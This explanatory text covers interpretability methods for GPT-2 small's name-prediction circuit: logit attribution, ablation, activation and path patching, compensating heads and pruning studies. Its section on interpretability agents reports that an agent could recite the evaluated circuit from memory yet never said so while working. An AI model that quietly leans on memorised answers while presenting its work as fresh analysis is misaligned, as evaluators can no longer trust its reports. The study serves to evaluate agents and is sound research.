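The eight differences average 3.55. The softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so the right name is typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. (TransformerLens rounds the average to 3.5, which gives 33.) Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 on 100,000 prompts, so the eight prompts seem typical in this respect.

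The probability of "Mary" would be a less precise measure than the logit difference because it depends on more than the choice between the two names. For a similar sentence, in which John gives away a bottle of milk, GPT-2 small assigns 70% to "Mary", 4.7% to "the", 4.5% to "John" and 4.1% to "them". To assign 70% to "Mary", the model also has to determine that a person probably comes next and that a name is more likely than a pronoun. A head that raised the logits of both names equally would make "Mary" more probable but leave the logit difference unchanged.

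This is also why GPT-2 small's reported scores on the task differ. Wang and colleagues found that it ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although the right name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer such as "the" as a failure.

The measure is also practical because, like a single logit but unlike a probability, it is the sum of contributions from the model's components.

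### Direct logit attribution

Let x be the final residual stream at the last token, and let u_Mary and u_John be the vectors that the unembedding uses to compute the two logits. Their difference, d, is the direction in the residual stream that favours "Mary" over "John":

d = u_Mary − u_John

logit difference = (d · x) / σ + (b_Mary − b_John)

Here σ is the divisor in the final layer normalization, and b_Mary and b_John are the fixed bonuses. Since x is a sum of the embedding and everything that the heads and MLP layers wrote, each of them has its own share of the total. For a head with output h at the last token, the share is:

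direct contribution of the head = (d · h) / σ

This method is called direct logit attribution. On the first prompt, σ is 19.57, so a head whose output had a dot product of 40 with d would contribute about 2.04 to the logit difference. A positive contribution means that the head favours the right name over the wrong one, which it can do by raising the right name's logit, lowering the wrong name's logit, or both.

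Each component is divided by the recorded layer normalization divisor. Weight processing has already accounted for the rest of layer normalization, and the fixed biases cancel across each pair of prompts. As a check, TransformerLens applies the formula to the whole residual stream and gets 3.552, which matches the average computed from the logits.

With compatibility mode on, a few lines compute the contributions of all 144 heads. The list `prompts` holds the eight texts, and `right` and `wrong` hold the names with their leading spaces:

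```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompts)
r = [model.to_single_token(name) for name in right]
w = [model.to_single_token(name) for name in wrong]
d = (model.W_U[:, r] - model.W_U[:, w]).T               # prompt, 768

h = cache.stack_head_results(layer=-1, pos_slice=-1)    # head, prompt, 768
h = cache.apply_ln_to_stack(h, layer=-1, pos_slice=-1)  # divide by sigma
contribution = (h * d).sum(-1).mean(-1).reshape(12, 12)
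```

Keeping the divisor fixed is only an approximation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, normalized what was left, and took the change in the logit as the true direct effect. On ordinary text, the approximation was off by 49% of the average effect across GPT-2 small's heads. The error was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned to work without layer normalization.

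The error is probably much smaller than 49% for the name task, which uses a logit difference, because Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of a single token. Suppose that removing a head lowers the divisor by 1%. Everything left in the stream is then scaled up by about 1%, which changes a logit of 18 by 0.18 but a logit difference of 3.55 by no more than about 0.04. A change of that size matters for a head that contributes 0.05 but is negligible for one that contributes 3.

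### From layers to heads

Adding up the contributions layer by layer shows where the preference for the right name appears. This is a form of the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens takes the residual stream x_n after some layer n and treats it as if it were the final one:

lens(x_n) = softmax(W_U norm(x_n))

In the largest GPT-2 model, the first layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, which then improved gradually and often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. But when the model had to copy a word from a repeated phrase, "when people say plasma", it predicted the second "plasma" correctly, yet the word appeared in the lens only in the very last layers.

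TransformerLens uses the final divisor at every layer, so its lens is a running total of direct contributions. For the eight prompts, the total stays near zero until layer 7. Almost all of the gain comes from attention layer 9, and attention layers 10 and 11 then reduce the total. The MLP layers add very little directly, which makes sense because the task is mostly to move a name from one place to another.

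The early layers may still matter despite the flat start, because the logit lens detects information only if it already points towards output tokens, and early layers may store the same information in another form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed training a correction for each layer. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), critics object that the corrected version tends to jump to the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

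The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), instead estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the final residual stream, averages this over a thousand prompts, and uses the average in place of the remaining layers. This can make earlier layers readable, but by design it includes effects that pass through later layers. The plain running total is therefore better for measuring how much each component contributes directly to the logits.

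Splitting the attention layers into heads narrows the search a great deal. Two heads in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9, contribute strongly to the right name, and L9H9 has the largest share of any head, 2.99 on average. Two later heads, L10H7 and L11H10, reduce the right name's advantage over the wrong one and account for the decline after layer 9. L10H7 contributes roughly −1.9, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven. A few other heads have smaller effects in either direction. L9H9's share is 84% of the total, but this is not the fraction of the behaviour it explains, because large positive and negative shares cancel in the sum.

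A head can also receive a large share of the credit without really contributing to the prediction. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a small four-layer model in which six heads in layer 2 together erase about 90% of what an earlier head, L0H2, has written. Direct logit attribution still counts the erased output. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credited L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". It gave L0H2 similar credit after the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt.

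Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, and the average here is over eight such prompts. A head that always favoured "Mary" would gain on one prompt of a pair and lose the same amount on the other, so L9H9's average of 2.99 can't come from a fixed preference for certain names.

### The same pattern with opposite effects

Direct logit attribution has narrowed the attention patterns to examine from 144 to four. In each pattern, only the last row, for the final "to", matters here.

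In the first prompt, L9H6 and L9H9 attend from "to" to "Mary", and so do L10H7 and L11H10, which lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on many more prompts. They call L9H6, L9H9 and a third head, L10H0, name movers, and these gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. They call L10H7 and L11H10 negative name movers because these heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of those names. Someone who had only the heat maps would probably have put all five heads in one group.

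A further split of the formula shows how this can happen. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each head's direct contribution among the positions it attends to. In the notation used here, the share of key position j is:

contribution through position j = A_ij · (d · W_O W_V x_j) / σ

The attention weight A_ij is never negative, so the sign of the contribution depends on the second factor, which comes from the OV circuit. If two heads both give "Mary" a weight of 0.6, but the second factor is 5 for one head and −3 for the other, they contribute 3.0 and −1.8 through that position. Their heat maps would show the same value for "Mary". Weighting the patterns by vector length, as in the previous section, would not reveal the difference in sign either, because length is never negative.

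To check the OV circuits, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and calculated what a head would write if it gave that position all its attention. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, the figure was 98%, so these heads copy names about as well as the name movers but with the opposite sign.

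This also happens with predictions other than names. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) studies GPT-2 on a task in which a true answer competes with a false one, and the heads that favour the true answer have similar attention patterns to those that favour the false one. L10H7 seems to oppose the right answer because it lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers already predict and that have appeared in the text, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023).

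The attention patterns support the conclusion that whatever these heads write at the last token comes mostly from the position of "Mary", not from either "John". They don't show what the heads write, which is why L9H9 and L10H7 look alike. They also don't show why the heads attend mostly to that position. "Mary" is the only name that occurs once, but in the first prompt it is also the second name and the one nearest to the verb "went". The swapped prompt, where "John" is the right answer and comes first, can rule out explanations based on a fixed position, but it can't show how the model tells the two names apart.

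### Guesses that a test could refute

A head at the last token cannot easily detect that "John" occurs twice. If it gives each "John" a weight of 0.3 and both positions supply the same vector, the result is the same as a weight of 0.6 on a single "John". Detection is much easier at the second "John", where a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token. Another head can then move the result to the last token.

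The final step could work in two ways. The model might bring both names to the last token and have an MLP layer remove the repeated one. Or the repetition might keep the name movers from attending to "John", so that they copy only "Mary". The observations favour the second, since attention heads make almost all of the direct contributions and the strongest ones attend to "Mary". This leads to three guesses, each with a prediction:

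1. L9H9 supplies the right name. If we set its output at the last token to zero and the other heads carry on as before, the average logit difference should fall from 3.55 to about 0.57. A much smaller fall would mean that either the guess or the assumption about the other heads is wrong.
2. Earlier heads notice the repetition at the second "John". A duplicate-token head should attend from position 10 to position 2, and an induction head to "and" at position 3. L5H5, which had a very high induction score on random text, is an obvious candidate. If we replace the output of such heads at position 10 with their output from the swapped prompt, the model should shift towards the wrong name. If it doesn't, the guess is wrong.
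3. Other heads carry this information to the last token, so they should attend from position 14 to position 10. Replacing their output with the output from the swapped prompt should make L9H9 attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". If L9H9's pattern stays the same, these heads do not steer it, even if the logit difference falls for some other reason.

The order of the layers narrows the search because L9H9 can only use the output of earlier layers. The carrying heads must therefore be in layer 8 or below, and the heads that detect the repetition must be in earlier layers still. A researcher can look through the cached patterns for such heads, but many heads could attend to the right position by coincidence, or attend there and do something unrelated.

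If the model relies on repetition to reject "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should weaken its preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the prompt, inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the difference rose slightly to 3.64, so the added text alone did not cause the drop. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but it doesn't show which heads detect it.

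### Heads that act only through later heads

Direct logit attribution cannot find the heads in the second guess. They write at position 10, but the model computes the next token's logits only from position 14, so their direct contribution is zero no matter how much the prediction depends on them.

The carrying heads do write at position 14, but their direct contribution may also be close to zero. Their output only has to affect the queries in layer 9, and a vector can do that without pointing towards either name. Sorting heads by direct contribution would put such a head near the middle of the list, among heads that do nothing for the task.

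The method can also miss part of what the name movers do. L10H7 reads the residual stream after L9H9 has written to it, so some of L10H7's negative contribution to "Mary" may be a response to L9H9. Direct logit attribution assigns all of that contribution to L10H7. To measure how much of it depends on L9H9, a researcher has to change L9H9's output and rerun the later layers.

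## Testing a reading by changing the activations

If the last section's first guess is right and the other heads behave as before, removing L9H9's output at the last token should cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to about 0.57. TransformerLens ran this test on the eight prompts and got 2.92. Other parts of the model compensated for almost 80% of the expected drop.

Attention patterns and logit contributions describe a run as it happened. An intervention like this one shows what the model would have done otherwise.

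### Removing a head's output

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. Zero ablation is the simplest kind. This hook does it for L9H9, at the last token only:

```python
def remove_head(z, hook):        # prompt, position, head, 64
    z[:, -1, 9] = 0              # head 9, last token
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompts, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
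```

Caching the ablated run shows which heads compensated for the ablation. L10H7, which normally works against the right name, opposed it by about 1.0 less, and L10H10 favoured it by about 0.8 more. The final layer normalization also divided by a number about 4% smaller, which is far too little to explain the result. A small drop after an ablation can therefore mean either that the head did little or that other heads compensated for its absence.

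A large drop after zeroing a head can also be misleading, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant, as models do with massive activations. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. The effect of zeroing a head also depends on how the library processed the weights. In compatibility mode, the head's value bias stays in place, but with the original weights the same hook removes it too.

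Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps whatever is constant across those texts and removes what varies, so the choice of texts determines what the test measures. For the name task, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because a name occurs twice in every ordinary prompt and averaging over those would have preserved information about the repetition. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that a verb's activation was never mixed with a noun's.

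### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching asks whether an activation carries the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. It takes two prompts with different right answers:

1. Run the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and cache its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, which has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that "John" becomes the right answer.
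3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one activation with its value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

The usual score puts the result on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean one:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the other name. On the eight prompts, this difference averages 3.55 for the clean runs and −3.55 for the corrupted runs. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that restores the clean behaviour scores 1, so a patch that brings the difference to 0 scores 0.5. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible.

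TransformerLens patched the residual stream at the start of every layer, one position at a time. Up to layer 7, only the patch at position 10, the second "John", had much effect, and it restored almost all of the clean result. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to position 14, the final "to".

The two prompts differ only at position 10, so patching the stream there before layer 0 turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, only the stream at position 14 can affect the prediction. So we already knew the information would start at position 10 and end at position 14. We learn from the experiment when it moves, and that the positions in between play no important part in carrying it.

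Patching the outputs of whole layers showed that attention layers matter and MLP layers mostly do not, except for the first MLP layer, which matters for almost anything GPT-2 small does. TransformerLens suggests that this layer works as an extension of the embedding. Patching single heads identified three groups: the early heads L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9; the middle heads L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10; and the late heads that direct logit attribution had already found.

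Patching can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Both call for a name, and both have the same two names at positions 2 and 4. A head that helps the model predict a name rather than another kind of word would score about 0, even if removing it would ruin the prediction. Patching also identifies components without showing how they connect.

### Patching where a head looks, or what it copies

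A head's output depends on its attention pattern and its values, and a hook can patch either one alone. If patching the pattern restores the clean answer, the head attends to different positions in the two prompts, whereas if patching the values restores it, the values at those positions differ. For most heads, the scores for patching the pattern and the values separately add up to roughly the score for patching the whole output.

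| Heads | Patching only the pattern | Patching only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Early: L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | Large effect | Almost none |
| Middle: L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Little effect | Large effect |
| Late: L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | Large effect | Almost none |

The middle heads attend from the last token to position 10 in both prompts, but the information there differs. This fits the guess that these heads move information about the repetition to the last token. The late heads attend to whichever name is correct, so their patterns differ between the prompts.

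The two prompts are identical up to position 9, so L9H9's values at both names in the first clause are the same in both runs, and swapping them changes nothing. This result does not show that the values are unimportant. To test what L9H9 copies, a researcher would need a pair of prompts with different names in the first clause.

### Following one connection at a time

The middle heads could affect the prediction by many routes. The last section's third guess was about one of them, in which these heads steer the attention of L9H9. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test a single route from a sender head to a receiver, such as the query of L9H9:

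1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, and save the activations of both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered run. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers and normalization recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have had in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, replacing only the receiver with the saved value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

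Holding the other heads fixed stops them from passing on the change, so any effect on the receiver came directly from the sender or through MLP layers. The altered prompts contained three unrelated names, and each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, the method found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, it found L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Wang and colleagues call these four S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence, the person who gives. On average, the four heads put an attention weight of 0.51 on the repeated name. Patching all four paths at once shifted the name movers' attention from the right name towards the first mention of the wrong name, which confirms the third guess.

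One step earlier in the circuit, four heads affect the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the repeated name. L0H1 and L3H0 attend from the repeated name to its first mention. L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads and attend to the token after the first mention. So the second guess was also right, including its candidate head, L5H5.

The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' output from prompts in which one signal or both had changed. The table gives the resulting logit differences:

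| Signal about the name | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. Reversing the name signal alone only halved its preference for the right one. A simple sum fits all six results well:

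logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when unchanged and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name.

The position signal comes from the early heads. Altering it in their output had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8%. The early heads thus output a kind of pointer to the first "John". The pointer probably gives the distance between the two mentions, since patching from prompts with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56).

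Path-patching results, like those of ordinary patching, depend on the altered prompts. They also depend on which components the researcher holds fixed. A "direct" effect here includes any effect that passes through an MLP layer.

### Blocking attention between two positions

An attention pattern covers many pairs of positions, but a reading is often about only one, such as the link from "John" at position 10 to "to" at position 14. A researcher can cut that link by setting its attention score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. This code cuts it in every head of layers 7 and 8:

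```python
def block(scores, hook):         # prompt, head, query, key
    scores[:, :, 14, 10] = float("-inf")
    return scores

names = [f"blocks.{n}.attn.hook_attn_scores" for n in (7, 8)]
logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompts, fwd_hooks=[(name, block) for name in names])
```

If the account so far is right, the logit difference should fall and the name movers should attend more to "John".

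Blocking a position before the softmax complicates the measurement, because the softmax moves the blocked weight to other positions. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6, each of the two "John" tokens 0.1 and the start token 0.2. With "Mary" blocked, each "John" gets 0.25. The head now copies "John" more strongly, so the drop in the logit difference exaggerates what "Mary" contributed. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this, but leaves a row that sums to 0.4, which the head never produces on its own.

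McDougall and colleagues used a gentler variant that kept all the weights and replaced the vectors arriving from selected positions with averages. In every version, information can still take an indirect path, such as from position 10 to position 12 in one layer and on to 14 in another. So even if blocking the direct path from 10 to 14 has no effect, the model may still be using position 10.

### The full circuit for the name task

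A circuit is a part of a model that accounts for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Tell the token after the first "John" what came before it |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
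| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry the result to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly matter when the name movers are missing |

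Most of these heads matter at only one position, so the circuit uses just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the circuit, including one for faithfulness and one for minimality. To test faithfulness, which here means that the circuit performs like the whole model, they mean-ablated every head outside it. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56. To test minimality, they checked whether every head in the circuit makes a difference in at least one setting. All of them did, though some accounted for as little as 1% of the logit difference.

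The third test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the heads were chosen at random or class by class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. The model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

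The 87% is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A much simpler circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear-cut early heads, scored within 0.1 of the full model. It did worse than the full circuit only on completeness. The score also compares two averages, so a circuit can do well even if it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which ran normally throughout. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The account also does not extend far beyond its original prompts. When the correct name appears twice too, the S-inhibition heads also attend to its second mention, and the circuit does not explain why.

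### Why two heads oppose the right answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers hedge, so that the model loses less when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a more general job, which they call copy suppression:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
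2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations such as "war" more likely.

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. In a simplified test of the QK circuit, a query that predicts a token matched that token's key better than any other for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

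To see how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything from the head's output except the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next. From each of those vectors, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. This reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, measured against a mean-ablation baseline. They do not explain precisely when the head suppresses a token, or how strongly.

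In the name task, L10H7 suppresses the name movers' prediction of "Mary". Removing L9H9 in TransformerLens weakened that prediction, so L10H7 had less to suppress, which explains part of the surprisingly small drop.

### Heads that take over

McDougall and colleagues found that the backup name movers respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the name more and copy it themselves. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Someone who knew only that figure could reasonably have concluded that the three heads were irrelevant.

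McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation. The rest comes mostly from backup heads, and nobody has fully explained how these detect the loss. The effect does not seem to depend much on the residual stream direction that represents the name.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since McDougall and colleagues also saw copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

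Direct logit attribution measures L9H9's direct contribution in a normal run, where the head supplies most of the preference for the right name. Ablation measures the effect of removing the head, and the model can still prefer the right name because later heads compensate. Patching L9H9's output can also trigger compensation, since later heads still respond to the change. Path patching to the final residual stream avoids this by holding the other heads fixed.

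### Does a clear pattern mean an important head?

Pruning studies remove heads to see how many a model needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved.

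This result doesn't show that the other 88 heads are useless, because Michel and colleagues removed each one alone, and the rest of the model could compensate. When they removed more and more heads together, starting with those the model was least sensitive to, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads because they kept training the model while they pruned it. Each head had a gate, and a penalty pushed the gates to close. An English-to-Russian model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality on a scale of 0 to 100. The remaining heads could adapt during this training, and some took on a second role. The result therefore shows how few heads a model can learn to work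 with, which is fewer than the original model uses.

In these models, the heads with clear attention patterns were mostly also the important ones. The heads that survived longest attend to a neighbouring word or follow a grammatical relation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that heads attending to neighbouring words were among the least important, but the original paper contradicts this.

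The one clear exception was the head in the first layer that mattered most, according to a method that traces the output back through the network. This head rarely gave any single word a large weight, so a researcher looking only for sharp patterns would have missed it. Its largest weight tended to fall on the rarest word in the sentence.

A head can also have the right attention pattern but matter little for the task. Suppose a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and then gives an eleventh country. Induction heads seem like natural candidates for explaining how the model learns from these examples. The rival candidates are function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself ("give the capital"). To find them, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts and insert the average into prompts with scrambled answers. A head scores highly if this makes the right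 answer more likely.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But the scores are related, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of the heads in its model. Removing the top induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too.

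Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads then hurt accuracy no more than ablating random heads, while ablating the function-vector heads still hurt it badly. Earlier ablations had probably overstated the importance of induction heads because some of the heads they removed were also function-vector heads.

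This does not refute Olsson and colleagues, who instead measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads began as induction heads early in training and changed later, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

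The attention pattern alone may not distinguish induction heads from other heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the most influential heads in GPT-J, an open model, attend to the answers in the prompt's examples, as induction heads would. But on repeated random tokens, several of these heads did not behave like induction heads.

### Unnatural inputs and failed transfers

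Every intervention puts the model into a state it did not reach by itself. Zeroing a head can give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. Replacing a head's output with its average can also create an unnatural vector. If the head outputs one vector for "the first name is repeated" and another for "the second name is repeated", their average may correspond to neither. Patching uses real activations, but in combinations that may never occur naturally, for example when the residual stream at the last token encodes "Mary" while an earlier head still indicates "John".

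If repeating a test with another method gives similar results, they are less likely to come from one particular kind of damage. Yin and Steinhardt found such agreement when they replaced heads' outputs with zeros, averages or the output of a random head. However, other heads can compensate under all three methods.

Restoring a head's activation can repair the answer in the same prompt without showing that the activation contains the computation, such as "give the capital". If it did, the activation should also work in a different prompt. A June 2026 study tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The head activations it tested did not cleanly carry the requested computation into another prompt. Some had no effect, and others changed the output in ways that had little to do with the task.

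The same method did transfer known function vectors into prompts that left the task open, so it can detect at least some transfers. Overriding a task that the prompt already specifies is harder, and the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations. The negative result therefore applies only to the heads and tasks studied, but it is still a good reason to treat repair and transfer as separate claims.

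### AI agents with the same tools

Working out what each head in a circuit does takes researchers a lot of time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model now well behind the best. They gave the agent a list of the components in each of six published circuits, including the one for the name task, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could run the logit lens, patch activations, read attention patterns and write new prompts. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

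A second model, GPT-5, compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. They matched often but not consistently, and a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single step did about as well. The agent had also designed sensible experiments, such as prompts in which both people act or the same person appears twice, but these did not count toward its grade.

The published answers were not always reliable either. One paper describes L2H6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token the largest attention weight only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the label would have lost marks.

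A more serious problem was that Claude, when asked directly, could recite most of the name-task circuit from memory, down to the layer and number of the heads, though it made a few mistakes, such as listing L2H2 among the duplicate-token heads. It never mentioned recognising the circuit while working on the task. Haklay and colleagues then mixed increasing amounts of noise into the tool results. Performance fell sharply once the mixture was more than 70% noise, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, performance hardly changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still make out the real result through the noise.

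They proposed swapping heads as an alternative that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their QK circuits, or their OV circuits, should barely change the model's output. A good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published classes for the name task scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings −0.28. The test can show that heads belong together, but not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

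## What an attended position holds and why a head chose it

In the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains only the token's embedding and its place in the text, so a large attention weight can safely be read as attention to the token that labels the column. This reading is unsafe in later layers, where each position also holds whatever earlier heads have moved there, and a head may use only that information. One example from TransformerLens is a full stop that contains a summary of its sentence. A head that attends to it may move the summary but not the information about whether the sentence ended in ".", "!" or "?".

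### A full stop that holds its sentence

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found summaries of this kind. In their short stories, one person hates parties, another loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text stops at "John feels very". Pythia-2.8B, an open model, then has to predict a word like "excited" or "nervous". The heads that mattered for this prediction attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words themselves.

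To test what the commas in a story held, researchers patched in value vectors from a story with the opposite feelings. They froze the attention patterns so that the heads would keep attending to the commas. Patching the phrases and their commas together cut the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the phrases cut it by 38% and patching only the commas cut it by 37%, so the commas carried about as much of the sentiment as the phrases did.

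The summaries at the full stops mattered more when the text describing feelings was further back. With no extra text after each sentence about parties, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens added, the ratio rose to 1.15.

The effect also appears in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the direction that represents sentiment from the model's residual stream. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%.

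Models do this to different degrees. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions about a few stated facts. They replaced the residual stream at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with its value from a text that began "Ben is purple", and asked whether Ben is purple. In a DeepSeek model, the answer matched the transplanted sentence about 60% of the time when they patched layer 4 and about 20% of the time when they patched other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 small, but patching had little effect on a Gemma model.

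They also zeroed whole positions. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the full stops and the question mark were both necessary and sufficient for a right answer. The same was true in one of the DeepSeek model's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence of a summary than the transplanted full stop, because every prompt ends in a question mark and the model probably produces its answer there.

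*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from text lowers accuracy, especially on long documents. This fits the idea that models store information at such tokens, but accuracy may also drop because text without punctuation is harder to understand.

### How much of its own token a position keeps

A full stop has little meaning of its own to lose. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of any token survives in BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map to recover a token's original embedding from the vector at its position. A token counted as recovered if the result was closer to its own embedding than to any other in the same text. Even in the last layer, the map recovered 93% of tokens.

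They then estimated how much each input token contributed to each vector by calculating how strongly a small change to the token's embedding would change the vector. After the first layer, a position's own token had a median share of 30.6%. This median fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own in 30% of cases.

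These results are compatible because a vector can identify its token even if most of the vector comes from elsewhere. Recovery was also fairly easy, since the map only had to pick the right token out of the 58 in an average text. The shares are based on a linear approximation and do not measure amounts of information.

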